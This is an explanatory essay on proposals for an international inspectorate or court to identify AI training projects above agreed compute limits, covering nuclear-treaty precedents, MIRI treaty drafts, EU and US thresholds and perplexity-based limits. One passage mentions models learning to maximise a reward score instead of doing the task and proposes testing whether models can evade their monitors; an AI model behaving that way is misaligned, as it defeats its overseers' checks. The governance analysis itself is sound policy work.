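# An international court or monitoring body to identify large AI projects subject to restraint

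## What kind of institution is being proposed, and why?

An international monitoring body for AI would be a treaty organisation that identifies which AI projects exceed an agreed limit, where they run and who is responsible for them. An international court for AI would be a permanent panel of judges with the power to settle disputes over those findings. Neither exists, but researchers and campaigners have been proposing the monitoring body since 2023, usually modelled on the inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons. Proposals for a court are much rarer, and under the most detailed drafts, diplomats or a council of states would settle disputes instead.

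The purpose is restraint, meaning any agreed limit on AI development, but proposals differ considerably in the limits they would set. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants to ban the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, unless someone can guarantee their safety. It would also require an international agency's approval for new training above a certain size. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a flat ban, civilian and military, on systems that take more than a fixed amount of computing to build. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind and recommends a milder approach. Development above a threshold could continue under audit, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause it if the risks were unacceptable.

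Each of these rules applies only to projects above a certain size, so it binds nobody until someone has established that a particular project, at a particular site, exceeds that size. A developer just over the threshold has a strong incentive to report being just under it.

A government could identify large AI projects run by companies on its own soil, but the case for an international body comes mostly from rivalry between countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries that bound no one else might gain a couple of years. They also expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so neither would trust the other's declarations.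 The six-month figure is a guess from 2025 and the gap may have changed since, but the argument holds for any gap short enough to worry about.

None of this shows that restraint is a good idea. Scher and colleagues want a halt because they think superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could wipe out humanity. They accept that a halt would mean giving up useful AI, cost industry money and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Someone who finds these drawbacks too great can still ask whether inspectors could apply a limit to the right projects if states agreed on one.

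### Training runs, chips and data centres

A current AI model is a huge list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is any computation that sets or changes those numbers. Training begins with pre-training, which adjusts the parameters to general patterns in very large datasets, and continues with post-training, which fits the model to particular tasks. Running the finished model for users, called inference, does not change the parameters. Training and inference can happen on the same machines, which makes inspection harder.

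Compute is the computing power used in either kind of work. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The NVIDIA H100, an AI chip commonly used as a yardstick, can perform about 990 trillion of these a second at the precision usual in such counts. At full speed, 16 H100s would therefore perform 10²² operations in about a week. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size needs a thousand times as much compute, or 16,000 H100s at full speed for about a week, or fewer for longer. In practice, chips run well below their top speed, so a real run needs more chips or more time.

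Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do rather than how much compute is used to train it. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas the number of computing operations is fairly easy to define and measure. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, so this number can serve as a first filter. It is no more than a first filter because the link is only an observed pattern, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires.

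The other attraction of compute is that it is physical. Developers wire thousands of AI chips together in data centres that have the power and cooling to run them. Few companies control the supply of these chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only builder of the machines that TSMC uses. Scholefield and colleagues quote earlier research that called compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, suppliers can withhold it and inspectors can count it. Software has none of these properties, so nearly every proposal targets the hardware.

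### Finding facts, deciding cases, imposing consequences

Phrases such as "an IAEA for AI" tend to cover three jobs that require different people and different powers. One is fact-finding, the work of an inspectorate, which collects declarations, visits sites and reports what it finds. For example, its inspectors might report 20,000 AI chips in a warehouse, with logs that suggest a training run well over the limit.

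The owner may answer that the chips were serving an existing model to customers, or that the inspectors counted four separate runs as one. A court's job is to decide whether the owner or the inspectors are right, and what the treaty means by one run. Its judges should have no stake in the answer, and its ruling binds those within its jurisdiction.

If the judges side with the inspectors, governments still have to enforce the ruling, because only they can stop the next shipment of chips, freeze the owner's assets or put sanctions on the host country. They can act alone or through a council such as the UN Security Council.

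The two inspectorates that AI drafters most often copy do the fact-finding and very little of the rest.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, opened in 1957 under a 1956 statute. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The main promise it checks is in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The agency has 182 member states and, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, a 35-country Board of Governors and about 2,500 employees across all its work. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards, its term for these checks, in 190 states, with more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. By the middle of 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, more than the number of members, because a state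 can accept inspection without joining.

The IAEA's powers are largely limited to finding and reporting violations, and governments decide the consequences. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the case of Iran, where whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme. The IAEA inspected, found Iran in breach of the NPT and reported it to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. The sanctions led Iran to accept a deal that included cuts to its programme and extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, but the United States left it in 2018, after a change of administration, and restored its own sanctions.

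The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. It inspects sites, monitors the destruction of stockpiles and helps states prepare for chemical attack. States accepted the ban and the body that verifies it in the same treaty, whereas the IAEA was founded more than a decade before the NPT. The OPCW's strongest power is the challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site that can start within 12 hours of notice. It can also suspend a member's privileges, as it did to Syria in 2021 for violating the convention. Harsher measures needed the approval of the Security Council, where Russia has a veto and supported Syria, and none passed. In 2024 the United States concluded on its own that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil notes that the OPCW did not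 officially investigate the charge, so other states had to decide whether to trust the American finding.

In both organisations, member states on a board or council decide whether the inspectors' evidence amounts to a breach. Neither organisation has its own judges.

### From the atomic authority of 1946 to the AI treaties

In March 1946, a US government committee under Dean Acheson, with a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed the first institution of this kind, an Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself, while nations could do the harmless work under licence. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected the more obvious scheme, a ban policed by inspectors, because the panel thought such a scheme "holds no promise of adequate security" as long as nations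 ran their own atomic industries.

The panel wanted danger signals that were unambiguous and came early enough for other states to act. Giving the authority sole ownership of uranium mines would provide one, because any national mine would then be an obvious violation and inspectors would not have to work out what the ore was for. The panel also expected the line between dangerous and harmless work to shift, and made redrawing it one of the authority's standing duties.

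Its members deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Bernard Baruch, who took the plan to the United Nations that June, added it. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union by reversing the plan's order. He wanted to ban the weapons first and discuss checks afterwards, and he refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

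The Baruch Plan seems to have failed over more than its veto clause, and gentler wording on penalties would probably not have saved it. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted no outside control of any kind, and Washington would not surrender its bombs before controls were in place.

The idea came back for AI in 2023, when the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke in favour of an agency like the IAEA. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the possibilities into four kinds:

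- a Commission on Frontier AI, to establish what experts agree on, much as the UN's climate panel does;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set safety standards and help states apply them;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to spread access to advanced systems;
- an AI Safety Project, to pool researchers and computing power for safety research.

Only the Governance Organization, which the paper compares with the IAEA, might also monitor compliance. The paper expects adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult. It sees a definite need for monitoring only in managing rivalry between states, and says "maybe" for making AI safe in general. It treats the Atomic Development Authority as a forerunner of the Collaborative because the Authority would also have held a dangerous technology in international hands.

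Miotti's treaty, co-written with Akash Wasil, appeared the same year and turned monitoring into obligations. States would report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware. They would build the means to halt a training run before it crossed the cap or immediately after, and would report suspected violators to the Security Council. But the parties only promise to negotiate in good faith over an agency to verify all this, and they would settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choosing. When the treaty took effect, each state would therefore be checking its own compliance with the cap.

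The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American group where Scher and colleagues work, filled that gap with two proposals in 2025, each of which would ban AI training that uses more than a set number of operations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). Like the OPCW, the agency would have a conference of all parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. Five of the council's 15 seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but no member would have a veto. A simple majority could send inspectors to a suspected site in the United States or China over that country's objection.

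The November draft by Scher and colleagues removes that possibility. Its Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China and would act by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips and monitor training. The argument for this design is that it reflects who holds power over AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

The drawback is that the same council would do all three jobs. It would approve challenge inspections, could serve as what MIRI calls a neutral arbitrator, and on confirming a violation could demand more monitoring, require the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. If the United States accused China, China would be one of the two judges and could block the ruling. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each power's own intelligence services and, in the extreme case, on its willingness to act alone.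 That might work as an arms-control bargain between two rivals, but it is not a court, and a third country accused by both would have no independent body to turn to.

Later work has mostly focused on inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether laboratories are complying with limits on research, but leaves open what those limits should be.

As of December 2026, no international organisation may enter a data centre on its own authority, count the chips or rule that a training run was too large. Several governments run AI safety institutes, and the EU regulates general-purpose models within its own market. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The negotiators of the NPT could assign inspection to the IAEA, which had already been operating for a decade. States that wanted to limit AI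 would have to create an agency as well as agree on the limit. Wasil points out that they would have to do so without the shared sense of danger that the atomic bombs of 1945 gave the IAEA's founders.

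## Which AI projects would count as large?

The first attempts to list the world's advanced AI projects relied on public sources rather than measurements. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects* (2017), by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, listed 45 groups in 30 countries that were trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. A 2020 update by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum listed 72 in 37 countries. The three largest projects on the 2017 list were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate the brain that ended in 2023 without producing a powerful AI. Both lists depended on what groups had disclosed about their aims, so a company that trained a very large model but kept quiet about its ambitions might have been left out.

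A monitoring body would need a test of size that does not depend on what a project discloses about itself. Five quantities could serve as that test, and they differ in who can measure them, how early they can be measured, and which projects they would count as large.

| Measure | Who could measure it | When | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP in a training run | The developer, from its logs; inspectors, from chips and running time | An estimate before the run, a count during and after | Large but harmless models, perhaps for driving or medicine | Small, efficient runs, and compute that goes into using a model |
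| AI chips at one site | Inspectors, chip sellers, power companies | Before training starts | Data centres that only run finished models for customers | Training spread over many small sites |
| A company's total compute | The company, its cloud suppliers, chip sellers | At any time, if suppliers report | Cloud firms that rent out chips and train little | Projects split between several companies |
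| Spending or revenue | Accountants and tax offices | Usually after the financial year ends | Rich companies with minor AI projects | New firms with few sales, and state laboratories |
| What the model can do | Testers with access to the model | During training at best, normally after | Models that do well on tests but pose little danger | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |

Timing matters most for a ban. Revenue figures become available long after a training run, and a capability test needs a model that already exists, so neither can prevent the first dangerous model. Inspectors can count chips before training starts, and with less help from the developer. Chips are therefore the nearest equivalent to the uranium mines in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, but they are a much weaker sign of danger, because a data center full of them may only be running existing models for customers.

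### Counting the operations

The size of a training run depends on how many chips work on it, how fast and for how long:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run project. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 40% it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 3,250 chips.

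The same sum works for the other limits that drafters and legislators have chosen:

| Training compute | Where the limit appears | H100s for a 90-day run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI: report before starting | 3 or 4 | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI: ban on larger post-training runs | 33 | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI: ban on larger training runs | 325 | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU: presumption of systemic risk | 3,250 | 50 years |
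| 10²⁶ FLOP | US state laws and the 2023 federal rule | 32,500 | 500 years |

Inspectors who know only the number of chips and the dates of a training run can calculate the most computation it could have used, but not the actual amount. At full speed, 3,250 H100s would perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The actual total depends on utilisation, which outsiders can't easily verify to within a few percentage points. If the developer reports 35% instead of 40%, the calculated total drops from about 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, to 8.8 × 10²⁴.

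Engineers can check an estimate based on chip-hours against a second one, which counts six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Roughly two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 37 billion active parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also reports 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same peak speed. At full speed those hours would yield 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the two figures are consistent if utilisation was about 35%. To understate a run, a developer would have to falsify the size of the model, the amount of data and the chip-hours so that they still agreed.

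The count also depends on how an operation is defined. Many chips do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as on the usual 16-bit ones, so a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count for half. Scher and colleagues rule this out by using either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

### Why MIRI's draft stops at 16 chips

MIRI's drafts would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require a report on any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Runs below 10²² FLOP would face no oversight. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so owners of larger clusters would in effect have to register them.

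*Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It, the training clause in the version of the treaty with an ISIA, requires the report to be submitted before the training run, with all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline. It can also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The agency therefore uses the FLOP count to identify which runs to review, then examines the model itself to decide whether they can continue.

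The 16-chip limit makes the ban hard to break in secret. A cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or two years with perfect utilisation, which is impossible. By then the chips would be old and the trained model would probably not be worth having.

The lower limits are much less protected. The same 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so an unregistered owner could skip the reporting duty without much risk. In six months they reach 10²³ FLOP, the ceiling for post-training, which in this draft includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so someone with that much money could download an existing model, train it up to the legal limit in half a year, and keep going without owning a cluster that the rules cover.

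Twenty such clusters, costing around $10 million in total, would have nearly enough chips for a 10²⁴ run in 90 days if the owner could make them work together. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a workload, or are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits a second. They also cap combined memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s, because more memory at each site makes distributed training easier. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building are just within the limit, and a third would exceed it. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough not to affect ordinary people but low enough to make evasion awkward, and they call their figures guesses.

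The limits are guesses, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. They are cautious because Scher and colleagues regard a limit that is too high as much worse than one that is too low. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Anyone can download both models, so the ban would forbid developers to train from scratch models that many people already have on their computers. It would also cover large models built for harmless purposes. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore allows exemptions, for example for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, by a two-thirds vote of the executive council.

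### How the EU designates a model

The European Union has the nearest thing to a working procedure. Its AI Act does not ban large models. It puts extra safety duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and somebody has to decide which models those are. The rules are in European Commission's *Article 51* and European Commission's *Article 52*, and they work as follows:

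1. A model belongs in the category if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them once the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers assign chips to a run well in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, so the notice can arrive before training ends.
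3. With the notice, the provider may argue that this particular model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size.
4. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, it rejects it and the model stays in the category.
5. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It applies a list of criteria that includes the number of parameters, test results and the number of business users.
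6. A provider whose model the Commission has designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must bring new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months.
7. The Commission publishes the list of models and keeps it up to date, without giving away trade secrets.

The presumption is useful because the Commission does not have to prove that a model is dangerous, which would be slow and might be impossible. It needs only a number, and the burden of proof then passes to the company, which knows far more about the model. Step 5 covers small models with large effects, which the number would miss, but it works only if the Commission hears about them. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel supposed to raise the alarm has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting.

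Two features would not work well in a treaty that bans large runs. Notice two weeks after a developer crosses the threshold suits a duty to write safety reports, but it would come too late to prevent the crossing. A ban with a rebuttal procedure would also give every developer a reason to claim the exception, and a court or council would have to review the refusals. MIRI's draft avoids this second problem by making the threshold absolute and leaving exemptions to a vote.

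The EU's experience also shows how much depends on companies coming forward. The Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests for information, which the Commission sent on 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The Commission already knew of these companies, which were general-purpose developers of any size, not just the largest.

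### The American definitions

The United States introduced reporting rules before the EU did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including models they were still planning. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a fairly small model might help someone design a pathogen. The order also covered computing clusters in a single data centre with a peak capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which is more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025.

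California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This includes the computing used for the original training and for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes. The law's heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

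The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train. It also covered distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model, if their compute cost over $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

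A dollar threshold goes out of date quickly as computing prices fall. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. Once an H100 rents for less than about $1.43 an hour, that run costs less than $100 million, and a law with New York's original wording would no longer cover it, even though the model is the same.

### How many models each number catches

By June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the research institute Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that level. The count is a year and a half old and covers only models that developers had announced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

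Estimates like these are less reliable than they look, because most leading developers do not publish their training compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders had assumed far more.

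The American laws would therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world, which are exactly the models legislators wrote their definition to capture. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeded the threshold, which the word "most" leaves possible. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably catches more of Anthropic's models, and MIRI's would very likely catch them all. The main lesson for an inspectorate is that it could not build its list from published estimates, which were wrong about one of the best-known developers in the field.

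### Why a fixed number ages

The Anthropic disclosure is consistent with a long-running fall in the compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the requirement falls tenfold in a little over two years. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ by early 2029 and would then no longer exceed the threshold for MIRI's ban.

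Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and more plentiful, so more ordinary projects cross any fixed threshold. Such a threshold therefore misses small models that have become dangerous and includes large ones that have become routine.

One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold. European Commission rules require the Commission to amend the EU's threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary, and MIRI's draft gives its agency a similar power. But regulators will want to raise the threshold if they worry about paperwork and lower it if they worry about dangerous models.

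Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. They expect it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit an office with a fixed number of inspectors, but it wouldn't work as a ban, because the limit would rise with each new largest run and so wouldn't stop anyone.

Scher and colleagues accept that a compute limit cannot work on its own, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms. That follows from their aim but makes the inspectors' task much larger, because an algorithm can be a few pages of text. If states declined to police research, they would have to lower the compute limit every year or two, and each cut would bring thousands of smaller clusters under inspection.

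### Training after the first run, and compute at run time

The other weakness of a simple count is that it fits how developers built models in 2023, when most of the compute went into pre-training. Since then they have used much more compute for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which software rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. They have also built reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering and so use more compute on each question.

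The effect shows up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two years before, and the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts the growth at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. The exact size of the speedup therefore depends on the index, but the gap between 6 and 14 is wide enough that the method probably mattered.

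Legislators can cover reinforcement learning by counting its compute as part of training. MIRI's definition of a training run includes every process that changes the parameters, California's law includes later modifications, and the EU counts "cumulative" compute, so a developer can't split one large run into several small ones. Counting is harder when one company modifies a model that another company trained. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company making the modification generally becomes responsible for the model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule is lenient when a small amount of well-chosen training produces a large gain.

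These definitions don't count the compute used to run a model, because running it leaves the parameters unchanged. Suppose a company keeps its training just under 10²⁴ FLOP and then uses 10,000 H100s for a year to run the model as a large team of automated researchers. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times the training limit. None of this counts as training, but a limit on chips per site would cover the project. This is the best reason to register hardware as well as training runs, even for a treaty that is only about training.

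### Regulating the company instead

Some of these difficulties disappear if the rule applies to the developer instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, for instance more than a billion dollars a year, and for looking at how the whole company behaves.

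Much of the risk arises at the level of the company, from how well it guards its models against theft, how it uses unreleased models internally and how fast it hands research over to them. None of this depends on whether one training run took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 11 × 10²⁴. A company is also easier to track than its models. It may train dozens in a year, some of them never named, but it has one address and one set of accounts. And a spending test remains useful as algorithms become more efficient, since the leading companies tend to spend their savings on more AI work.

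The objection to financial tests is that they work poorly for newcomers. DeepSeek had little revenue when it released R1 in January 2025, so a $500 million revenue test would probably have missed it. A start-up can raise several billion dollars and train a frontier model before it has sold anything, so a spending test works better than a revenue test. Companies can also divide a project between subsidiaries and partners. California's law combines the revenue of affiliates for this reason, but not that of two independent firms that share a model.

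An international body would also struggle to define large projects by revenue or budget, because a government laboratory has no revenue and a military programme may not publish its budget. States would be unlikely to accept a treaty that inspected American companies but left out Chinese state institutes, or the other way round. Total compute under one organisation's control would be a fairer test, because it applies equally to a company, a ministry and a university. Rented chips would need to count towards the customer who directs the work rather than the cloud firm that houses them.

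A company-based rule is also not enough for a ban, because states that agree to prohibit training above a certain size still have to define that size. The company test is more useful for deciding who must keep records, accept resident inspectors and report plans in advance. California's combination of a company test and a compute threshold is sensible in principle, though the threshold may already be too high.

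### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the model more directly. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a shared limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a text that it did not see in training and records, for each token, the probability the model had assigned to the token that actually came next. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed, is the log-perplexity, which developers also call the loss:

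log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

A lower figure means better prediction. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test text, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

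Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a stated milestone. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, with perplexity "used alongside other evaluations". Neither the proposal nor the endorsement set a first limit. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the proposal also left open what the milestone would be, how to measure it and who would verify it.

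A perplexity threshold would reflect better algorithms as well as more compute. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the operations, the FLOP count falls but the model's perplexity does not change. This would fix the most serious flaw in fixed compute limits.

But the figure depends heavily on the test text and on how a developer divides text into tokens. OpenAI tested its models on its internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This seems fixable, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a competent third party could fairly easily build a common dataset for all the leading companies.

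They are more worried about cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but would still have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to every token containing that letter. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but a developer could find subtler ones, such as an unusual training objective or a dataset that worsens the score in ways that are hard to reverse. In some of these cases, even an honest auditor may be unable to tell whether the developer is cheating.

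Anthropic's answer came on 4 December. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it measures pre-training alone. Kaplan set OpenAI's loss figures beside scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which Faisal reports as follows:

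| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had improved greatly.

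*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Kaplan also expects developers to find ways to manipulate loss once it becomes a target. They might also pre-train smaller models and train them more heavily with reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

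The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggested. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit on perplexity alone, but OpenAI had proposed using perplexity together with other measurements. Pachocki had also conceded that perplexity ignores advances outside pre-training. Larsen and colleagues share most of the objections but would still welcome the limit, because even an incomplete limit would slow progress and the standard could be improved later. They warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then use them to catch up very quickly if the limit were relaxed or broken.

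A monitoring body would have trouble using either company's measure as its main test. Measuring perplexity requires the pre-trained model and a text it wasn't trained on, and a capability score requires the finished model. Developers can forecast the loss of a planned run quite well, but they could misreport the forecast. These measures would help with declared projects, where inspectors could use them to lower a compute limit that better algorithms had made too lenient. For an undeclared project, inspectors would have no model to test and would have to start from the chips, the buildings and the power supply.

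## How would the body find the projects, including hidden ones?

Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies that would struggle to hide them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A monitoring body could find most of the hardware by asking a fairly small number of owners where it is. It would then have to check that the answers were complete and look for owners who had not answered.

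### What states and owners would declare

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give states 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A state would report where each cluster is, which chips it contains and how many, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. It would send the ISIA an updated register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any chips moved, even within the country, so that inspectors could watch. Broken chips would count as working ones until the agency had certified their destruction, so an owner could not get working chips off the register by claiming they were broken. States would report planned training runs separately.

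The draft's list of what to register omits the owner and the customer, and an inspectorate would need both. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A register of owners alone would therefore list the site of an Anthropic training run under Amazon or Google. To estimate how much computing power five leading developers use, Epoch AI had to build a second database, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

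Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run, in about three days, far less than the 90 days between updates. Scher and colleagues would therefore register the largest clusters first. Under their timetable, authorities would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

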